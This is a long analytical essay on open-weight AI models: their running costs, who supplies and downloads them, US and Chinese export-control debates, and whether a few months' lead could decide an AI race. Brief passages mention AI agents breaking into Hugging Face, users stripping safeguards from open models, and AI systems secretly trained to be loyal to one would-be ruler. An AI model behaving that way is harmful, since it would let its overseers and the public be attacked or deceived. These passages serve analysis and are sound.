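
A 100-megabit home connection could download the file in about 31 hours. But 18 processors at $30,000 each would cost $540,000. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and these processors usually come eight to a server, so an owner would probably need three servers. Renting all 24 processors at $2 an hour each would cost about $420,000 a year.

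Like other large models, Kimi K3 is hard to shrink further. Kimi K2 uses only about 3% of its weights for any one token, which saves a lot of computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different weights. At 2 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would still take up 700 gigabytes, and its answers would probably get worse.

Most people therefore use large open models through a hosting company, which spreads the cost of the machines over many customers. They depend on that company much as they would on a closed laboratory, but they can switch to another host that offers the same model. RedMonk also considers Kimi K3 impractical to run locally, but puts its cost at about half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to @IT.

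Hosted open models can offer the same level of ability at a much lower price within months. AISI calculates that, on tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These are advertised prices, which may not cover the sellers' costs. Closed companies also sell cheap models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

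Two people with the same model can also get different results because one can run it for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on cyber tasks. With two million tokens per task, the model had an even chance of solving problems that take an expert about three hours. With ten million tokens, it had an even chance on problems that take an expert 10.5 hours. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, but open models probably also do better with more tokens, so a company with thousands of processors can get more out of published weights than a university with eight.

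### What one machine can do

Small open models are much easier to run. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion weights, which take up 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It uses only about 3 billion of them per token, so it also runs fast. In Epoch AI's table, Alibaba's hosted version scored 144.9 when it came out in February 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's flagship model of a year earlier, scored 142.0, and the original GPT-4 scored 126.0.

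On this index, a model that can run on one good home computer was about as capable as a leading closed model from the year before. The frontier had passed the small model's score by April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, so the small model was at least ten months behind when it was released, compared with four to six months on average for the best open models of any size.

The comparison probably overstates the small model's ability. The margins of error on the scores for Qwen and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overlap, and a 4-bit copy at home may do slightly worse than the version on Alibaba's servers. Benchmarks also tend to use short problems with clear answers. A model with few weights can't store as many facts as a large one, and people who rely on it for obscure knowledge or long projects may find it weaker than the index suggests.

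Alibaba has since published a newer model in the same family, Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion weights. It needs 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and its licence allows almost any use. The family's largest model has 2.4 trillion weights, which would need 1.2 terabytes, and Alibaba restricts its commercial use.

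## Who supplies open models, and whether they will go on doing so

Anyone with a good gaming graphics card can run one of Alibaba's small models, but only because Alibaba published its weights. Thousands of people adapt, test and study open models, but a handful of companies train nearly all the strong ones. If those companies stopped publishing weights, everyone else would have only the models already released.

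### What people download

Most open models reach the public through Hugging Face, which logs the downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's internal records to study 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the paper's nine authors work at Hugging Face.

Raw download counts are misleading because much of the traffic comes from software. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads an old Meta model whenever its developers test their code. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For most comparisons, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

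They measured concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If four suppliers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Ten equal suppliers give 0.10, and a monopoly gives 1. Because the index squares each share, small suppliers barely affect it. If a hundred hobbyists with 0.1% each replaced the supplier with 10%, the index would fall only from 0.30 to 0.29.

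Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of the downloads. In 2021 the index was around 0.3 to 0.6, depending on whether it is calculated by developer or by country. Most of the popular models were small ones that sorted text and images or turned them into numbers for search.

That changed with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose makers published its weights in August 2022. Hobbyists made thousands of LoRAs for particular artistic styles, and developers outside the top 20 increased their share from 20% to more than 50%. The index fell steeply, especially in early 2024.

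Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from Chinese organisations made up 17.1% of downloads and those from American organisations 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together accounted for 14%. More than half of downloads were of models made by individuals and online groups that Longpre and colleagues didn't assign to any country.

The longer trend shows up in the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads:

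| Share of downloads | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Models from individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Quantised models | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |

These figures count a download of a tiny image classifier the same as a download of a trillion-weight language model. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million. Download shares are therefore a better guide to who takes part in open AI than to who supplies its strongest models.

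### Who gets credit for an adapted model

The most downloaded developer of that final year was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. It repackages other developers' models, often by quantising them so that they fit on home computers, and trains no base models itself. The index changes a lot depending on whether the group counts as a supplier.

Suppose company A publishes a base model and 50 volunteers each publish an adapted version. Out of 100 downloads, 20 are of A's own file, one is of each volunteer's version, and 30 are of an unrelated model from company B:

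| Who gets the credit | Company A | Company B | Each volunteer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever adapted the model | 20% | 30% | 1% | 0.135 |
| Whoever made the base model | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.58 |

Both lines describe the same downloads accurately. The first shows that many participants are involved, and the second shows that they all depend on what appears to be a near-monopoly.

Longpre and colleagues used the second method for their chart of developers' shares over time, so the decline of Google, Meta and OpenAI isn't just a result of crediting volunteers for those companies' work. But their annotators traced only the most popular adapted models back to a base model, so the small developers probably still include many who are adapting a large company's model.

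A similar problem affects their most worrying result, that models with public training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. For an adapted model, the annotators considered only the data used in the adaptation. Their instructions were to mark a version of a fully documented model as "not disclosed" if its page mentioned no additional data. People who quantise a model usually have no additional data to mention, so the growth in quantised models could explain up to about 12 points of the 40-point fall, even if no company became more secretive. The rule can also overstate disclosure, because a model fine-tuned on public data counts as disclosed even if nobody outside the company knows what data its base model was trained on.

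Dependence on a few base models has become easier to see since the study ended. Researchers indexing government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China found 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of them, 23 of the 40 start at least partly from somebody else's open weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by the Japanese government, turned out to be an adaptation of DeepSeek's V3, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Qwen.

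A country that uses open models from DeepSeek or Alibaba is better off than one that rents a closed model, because nobody can switch off weights it has already downloaded. But it still depends on those companies for its next model, so it needs to know why they publish their weights.

### Why a company gives away an expensive model

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked a similar question about software in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002). They argued that programmers who write free code often gain a reputation that later gets them a job or funding, which is roughly what happened to Keller Jordan after Muon. Companies can gain by giving away one product to sell another, as a razor maker might give away razors to sell blades. Lerner and Tirole thought companies would be most tempted to do this when they were too small or too far behind to earn much from the first product.

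The products that free AI models help sell are mostly chips and cloud services. If a free model costs $100 million to train and leads other people to spend an extra $1 billion on chips, a chip maker with 80% of the market and a 50% profit margin gains $400 million. One with the same margin but 5% of the market gains $25 million, which is less than the model costs, so it would do better to let the leader pay for it.

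Releasing a free model can also hurt a company's rivals. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Meta's Llama models undercut companies that sell access to closed ones, without hurting Meta's own advertising business.

Chinese laboratories have further reasons to publish their weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that DeepSeek's release showed start-ups how much attention they could win from investors and recruits by doing so. Publishing also helps laboratories that don't have enough chips to both serve users and train their next model, because other companies can serve the published model instead. The government has mostly approved. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", although Webster notes that he asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech.

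David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West draw a gloomier conclusion from the same motives in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They argue that publishing a model does little to weaken the largest technology firms, because those firms still own the computing power, the data and much of the software that everybody uses to build on it. When outsiders improve a company's open model or its programming tools, the company can put the improvements straight into its own products. It can also use the word "open" to argue for lighter regulation.

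The razor-and-blades example supports them, since only a company that already dominates the chip market can afford to give the model away. Pricing supports them too. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how any company with servers can offer the same open model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Customers save a lot, but most of what they still pay goes to whoever owns or sells the machines.

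Widder and co-authors are less convincing about companies that earn their money by selling access to their models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A good free model takes customers from these companies and forces them to lower their prices. Open release seems to move money from one group of large companies to another. DeepSeek, which was in neither group, became one of the main suppliers of open models.

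### What the companies did in 2025 and 2026

If Lerner and Tirole are right, companies should publish when they are behind or when they sell something else, and stop when they have a leading model to sell.

OpenAI fits this well. It gave away gpt-oss just before launching the much stronger GPT-5, so the free model hardly competed with its main product. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI still delayed the model for extra safety tests and fine-tuned a copy for malicious tasks, to see what a user with the worst intentions could do with it.

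American laboratories could go further and publish their old flagship models, which earn less each year. The Manhattan Institute thinks they hold back partly because they fear distillation. The fear is reasonable, since a rival with the weights could train a student model on the original's full output probabilities instead of on finished text.

After years of publishing Llama's weights, Meta kept those of Muse Spark private in April 2026, then released a different model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights in August. A company that publishes mainly to hurt its rivals can easily stop once it has a stronger model. But two releases are too few to show what Meta's policy is, and Meta may not have settled on one.

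Nvidia has the steadiest motive to keep supplying open models. The Hindustan Times' editorial explains that a world of many small AI builders needs chips everywhere, while a few closed laboratories need them in only a few places. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia gains whenever people run more models, so the purchase makes sense, but it also means that the largest seller of chips will own the site where most people get their open models. Widder, Whittaker and West worry about this kind of control.

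Alibaba sells cloud services, so it should gain from free models too. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that Alibaba promised in July to publish the weights of its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max. But by mid-November it had unveiled a newer flagship without publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Perhaps Alibaba now thinks its best model is good enough to sell. The Chinese government had also proposed new export controls a month earlier, so this decision alone can't show whether Alibaba was acting on commercial motives or responding to the proposed controls.

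### The July letter

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies published an open letter asking American policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Nvidia's version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that competition from open models lowers costs, and that customers with their own copy of a model can't become locked into one provider. Microsoft's version (2026) compares open weights to the free software on which earlier American companies grew. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer can't control a model after releasing it.

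Counts of the letter's signatories range from more than 70 to nearly 150, probably because companies kept joining. The signatories include OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed. Their signatures are good evidence that they want to be allowed to publish weights, but weak evidence that they will. The Hindustan Times points out that the letter defends distillation as normal practice, although OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

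Smaller companies have a more direct interest. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes a separate letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies. Nearly half of the founders in a survey it cites used open-weight models in their products.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a ban but favours chip controls, compulsory safety tests and action against distillation. The Hindustan Times objects that all of these help companies that already have the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic's position ambiguous, because the company supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year.

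The argument became more concrete in September, when Anthropic published its findings on GLM-5.3's cyber skills and weak safeguards. Anthropic sells a closed competitor, but its concern isn't only self-interested. Ding and Anderson report that in October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. They also report that Z.ai carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. That may have helped those organisations, but it doesn't address flaws that somebody later finds with the model.

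Supporters of open weights answer that defenders need strong models they control. Their best example comes from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with closed models, but the safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This advantage is real, but closed companies could remove much of it by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

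### Washington hasn't agreed on a limit

American officials worry about Chinese open models both because people can misuse them and because they are Chinese. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that by August Chinese models handled close to 60% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, almost three times their share in January. Longpre and colleagues had decided not to use OpenRouter's figures because its customers and choice of models are unusual, so 60% is probably a poor estimate for the whole market.

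During the summer the US government considered measures that could have cut Americans off from Chinese open models. Rogin and Frankel found that most officials saw a threat but disagreed on what to do. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted the United States to release better open models of its own.

A ban would be hard to define. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a version improved by an American start-up and hosted in Europe. The question was still open in November, when the law website Lawfare published *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026). *Where the Weight Lies* begins by asking what a ban would look like and whether it could work.

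The leading American laboratories want Congress to exempt them from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting the exemption on condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once independent evaluators have judged each model safe enough. The schedule would address the main weakness of American releases, which are too irregular for anyone to plan around. But it would be difficult to find models that are good enough to compete with the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the laboratories' own products that the laboratories would agree to release them.

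### What China has proposed

China's limits are further along. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of these conditions, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

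- Its developers used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure, such as performance, safety, usage or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that had reached the first threshold. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit. Only four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold, and a laboratory could avoid it by making a slightly smaller model. The third condition matters most, because there are many rankings and a widely downloaded open model is quite likely to be in the top ten of at least one.

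The draft would also ban the export of certain AI technologies outright, including AI that can write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Tencent and Moonshot have already reacted. Ding and Anderson report that both companies reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before releasing them.

It is still unclear how much the licences would restrict open models. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, in the state newspaper Global Times, says companies publishing open models will get automatic licences, with "immediate approval upon filing". Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether this would be little more than paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which gives laboratories a reason to publish their current models before the rules are final.

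*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open models. But Beijing could always have stopped a release, as Webster points out, and it let DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 go ahead. The draft would add a routine point at which officials can block a release. Webster doubts they would do so from fear of dissidents, whom the state already watches closely. He thinks fear of cyberattacks on Chinese targets is a more plausible reason.

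Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after China's draft export controls came out, so open releases didn't stop. The consultation on the draft ended on 15 November, and at the start of December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) still described the rules as a proposal, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*. The part already in force requires exporters of the listed technologies to register with the commerce ministry first, although *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (Akin, 2026) notes that nobody yet knows exactly which activities this covers.

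### If the main suppliers stopped

One willing supplier is enough to give everybody a current model, so the supply is safe with several companies publishing, provided they would stop for different reasons. Suppose there are five suppliers, each with a 20% chance of stopping in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five stop is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five are in one country, and there is a 20% chance that its government forbids open releases, the chance of losing them all is at least 20%. The strongest open models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025, so the second calculation is closer to the real situation.

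Nobody could take back the existing models. Copies spread quickly, and Özcan and colleagues found thousands of versions on Hugging Face from which users had removed the safeguards. A hospital could keep using a downloaded model for the same work for years.

The model would fall behind, however. If open models are four months behind the frontier when the last supplier stops, they will be 16 months behind after one year and 28 after two. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a gap of 8 points would grow to 22 after one year and 36 after two. The model would also lack information about events after its training, and defenders who relied on it would face attackers with newer closed models.

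Other suppliers would fill some of the gap. If only the Chinese laboratories had stopped releasing open models, and nobody else had released anything better than gpt-oss, the best open model in April 2026 would have scored about 141 on Epoch AI's index, instead of the 151.6 that Kimi K2.6 reached. The difference is about nine months of progress at the frontier. The loss would be smaller if Nvidia, Meta or Google released a better model than gpt-oss, which they would have more reason to do without Chinese competitors.

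If every company stopped, public and non-profit bodies would be the only suppliers left. The Swiss model Apertus cost roughly a fortieth as much to train as Grok 4. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, that means a lag of

log 40 ÷ log 4 ≈ 2.7 years

The lag would stay at 2.7 years only if public budgets grew as fast as the leaders'. But open laboratories have so far done much better than this formula predicts, and public ones might too.

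A government could make even existing models harder to use. It can't delete every copy, but most people use the largest models through hosting companies, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose by breaking the law. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a developer has published the weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. If the United States forbade its cloud companies to host Kimi K3, an American start-up could still download the weights, but it would need about half a million dollars' worth of processors to run the model.

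## Whether a lead of a few months decides the outcome

Open models reach most levels of capability within months of closed ones, and how much those months matter depends on what a leader can do with them. People who fear lasting dominance argue that AI speeds up AI research, so the leader improves faster and faster. They also argue that rivals can't copy its methods quickly enough to keep up, and that a big enough advantage would let the leader control markets or even governments. If any of these claims is wrong, a short lead is much less dangerous.

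### What a lead is worth

Suppose capability doubles every d months on some measure, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, and the nearest rival is t months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

lead = 2^(t/d)

With a lag of four months, the value of the lead depends entirely on the speed of progress:

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
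| 12 months | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

The table assumes that the rival stays four months behind while everything else speeds up. If copying speeds up as much, and the lag also falls to one month, the leader is still only twice as good. AI agents could help a rival write training code or rediscover a method faster. They can't do much to speed up the building of a data centre, which takes months, and if the leader keeps its best model for its own research, nobody else can learn from the model's answers.

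A rival with an equally good model can also be at a disadvantage, because whoever has more compute can run more copies. By Abecassis and colleagues' estimates, the United States has about five times as much AI compute as China. If both countries used all their compute to run the same model, the United States could run about five times as many agents. Publishing the model's weights would not change that difference.

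### One project against the world

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a single AI project could pull away from everybody else. Both expected machines to transform the economy. The posts now make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.

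Yudkowsky thought a lead of a few months could decide the outcome. He argued that human researchers make discoveries without changing their own brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would become a better researcher, and each improvement would help it find the next. In his chapter of the same year, he compared this with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. That excess over 1 doubled the reaction every two minutes, and with an average below 1 the reaction would have died away.

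Hanson answered that economies grow because people trade and share. He thought people imagining future technology often picture small groups that make everything they need, although history has mostly moved away from such self-sufficiency. A capable AI would need a vast number of tools, methods and pieces of knowledge, and a project that built them all alone would compete with the combined work of everybody else. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools, including the mouse, partly to help it build better tools. Other people adopted the tools, and the team never got far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had improved only a small part of the team's work.

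Hanson's argument is strong against a project that cuts itself off from other researchers. Suppose 100 laboratories each make one useful improvement a month. Those that share gain 100 a month, and a laboratory that neither shares its work nor uses anyone else's gains one. But a laboratory that uses the others' improvements while keeping its own secret still gains 100, including one that nobody else has. Closed AI companies are much closer to this case.

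Yudkowsky also doubted that AI systems with different designs could exchange what they had learned. Hanson agreed that this was very hard, but thought the difficulty gave an advantage to systems that made sharing easier. The evidence since then is mixed. Researchers do share code, data and methods, and distillation passes skills between models of different designs. But companies train their models whole instead of assembling them from traded parts, and a LoRA works only with the base model it was made for. The evidence also counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a fairly small project winning through better insight, since the leaders have needed billions of dollars' worth of chips.

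### Whether AI research feeds itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong Yudkowsky's feedback loop is now. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. The loop produces a *self-sustaining acceleration* if progress keeps speeding up even when nobody adds people or chips. In their model this happens when

return to research × research gain from more capable models × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

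They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the middle term has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model scoring one point higher, which is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, must make research at least about 15% more productive.

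The true figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained roughly 16 points. That is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, which would put the loop further below the threshold.

I would not lean hard on that margin.

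The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would rise to about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The gain per point is probably rising too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

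An acceleration could also run out quickly. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls only to 50.5% of what it was, so training becomes about twice as efficient, and further work on the same part achieves almost nothing. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Software that already gets 50% of the possible speed out of a chip can at most double that speed.

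Outsiders might not notice when the loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how much of each improvement carries over into the next development cycle with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. At 0.9, the gains from an initial improvement of one unit shrink each cycle and add up to ten units. At 1.1, the gains grow each cycle, but the first few cycles look almost the same in both cases. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because of heavy spending on chips.

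### From capability to power

There is good evidence that a few months' lead hasn't been decisive so far. OpenAI's big lead with GPT-4 had nearly gone by late 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index about three and a half months after GPT-5 came out. If small leads already compounded, the same company should have stayed in front. This record is weaker evidence about the future, because AI did much less of the research in those years than it may do later.

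Money could make a lead last longer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second feedback loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Within one company, better models bring in revenue, which buys chips. That is the main reason to worry if OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the revenue from selling access to models. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors, not customers, fund most of AI laboratories' spending. A newcomer with rich backers can buy a cluster before it has any customers, as xAI did, and Google can use its advertising profits.

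Capability also takes time to change the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. A leader whose customers adopt AI this slowly can't take over many markets in four months.

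A lead in AI might bring political or military power without customers. If a model was much better at breaking into computers, a government could use it as soon as training finished. But the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and it didn't turn that lead into lasting control of the world. An AI lead might be different if the technology kept improving itself, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in areas where a computer can easily check the answer, such as software and mathematics. An advantage in those areas doesn't automatically produce factories, soldiers or public support.

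### How openness changes a race

If a lead can be decisive, openness matters because it shortens leads. In 2017, Bostrom concluded that the short-term case for openness was fairly simple, because more people benefit from an idea once it is published. In the long term, a rule that forced every company to publish might reduce investment, because inventors would earn less from their ideas. A single laboratory that chose to be more open, however, would probably speed up progress.

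For very advanced AI, Bostrom separated the *control problem*, which is getting systems to do what their designers intend, from the *political problem*, which is getting whoever has them to use them for the common good. He thought openness would make the control problem harder. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader.

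A leader in a close race can't easily stop to make its system safe. Bostrom's example is a safety method that takes six months to build and test once the rest of the AI works. A laboratory with a year's lead could spend those six months and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. Safety might also make a system worse, and Bostrom considers a safe system that runs a hundred times slower. If speed doubled every four months, a laboratory would need a lead of almost 27 months to accept that slowdown and stay ahead.

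Openness helps with the political problem because it makes one developer less likely to keep all the benefits. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose also have less reason to rush. Starting open and closing later, as OpenAI did, avoids tightening the race at the end, but Bostrom points out that a promise to share doesn't reassure anybody if the company can withdraw it.

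Who gains from openness depends on what is scarce. If progress depends on finding a few key ideas, secrecy favours large groups. Bostrom gives a simple formula for the chance that n researchers find all k ideas they need in y years, when each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r:

chance of success = (1 − e^(−r × n × y))^k

If r × y is 0.1, one researcher has about a 10% chance of finding a particular idea, and a group of ten has a 63% chance. If five ideas are needed and nobody shares any, the group is about 13,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If the first four have already been published, the group is less than seven times as likely to find the fifth. So if ideas are the bottleneck, openness helps small groups a great deal.

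If computing power is the bottleneck, openness helps whoever owns the chips. Bostrom thought openness would leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, because computing power was fairly widely distributed. AI chips are much less widely distributed in 2026, so publishing all the algorithms today would probably help the leading companies' nearest rivals more than it would help the public.

Bostrom was also not convinced that many AI systems could keep one another in check, partly because open development might lead everyone to build on the same code and share the same flaw. He was more hopeful that outside researchers could help with safety, since a team can fool itself more easily about how safe its system is than about how capable it is. He concluded that openness about safety methods and goals was good, while openness about code and science might become dangerous near the end of the race.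 People who care mostly about those alive today may judge openness more favourably, because the current generation would gain most from faster progress.

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) proposed a similar compromise. She would share papers and data more freely than complete code, and would publish the part of the code that sets a system's objective so the public could check it. Publishing that part works less well for language models, whose values come from training and aren't written in code that people could read.

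### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about caution mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

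A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures *enmity*, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than taking risks.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

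s = μ / (e × n)

Teams take fewer precautions when there are more teams, when they dislike one another more, or when skill matters less. If the formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

If everybody knows everybody's capability, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ / e

With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and its project ends in disaster 70% of the time. In a third version, teams know only their own capability. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

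| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Information also adds to the danger. Teams are safest when they know nothing about capability, their own included, because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead has a strong reason to skip safety precautions.

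In this model, openness increases the danger by bringing more teams into the race, making them more equal and showing them how close their rivals are. It reduces the danger if sharing the benefits lowers enmity between teams. The model can't show that a short lead is decisive, because it assumes that the first team to finish wins everything. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down and that teams choose once instead of reacting to each other over several years.

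Secrecy has a different effect in newer models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. The firms may race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is cheating. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance helps because nobody is trying to keep an agreement. For companies that want to slow down together, being open about what their systems can do seems more useful than secrecy.

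*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence, from people playing a simplified race. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Players in an experiment have much less to lose than a company or a government, but the result suggests that a leader can't make a race safe just by being careful.

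Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether countries should race at all. Supporters of racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the winner may gain less than supporters expect, and that one country's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race too. Their case is stronger if a lead of a few months isn't decisive, because a country would be accepting more risk for a smaller gain.

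### Too few hands or too many

People who fear concentration worry most about a small group seizing power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who takes over a country has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would remove this protection. The danger is greatest if the systems obey one leader, if somebody has secretly trained them to be loyal to him, or if only a few people can use the most powerful ones. A short lead might be enough for a coup, which can succeed in days.

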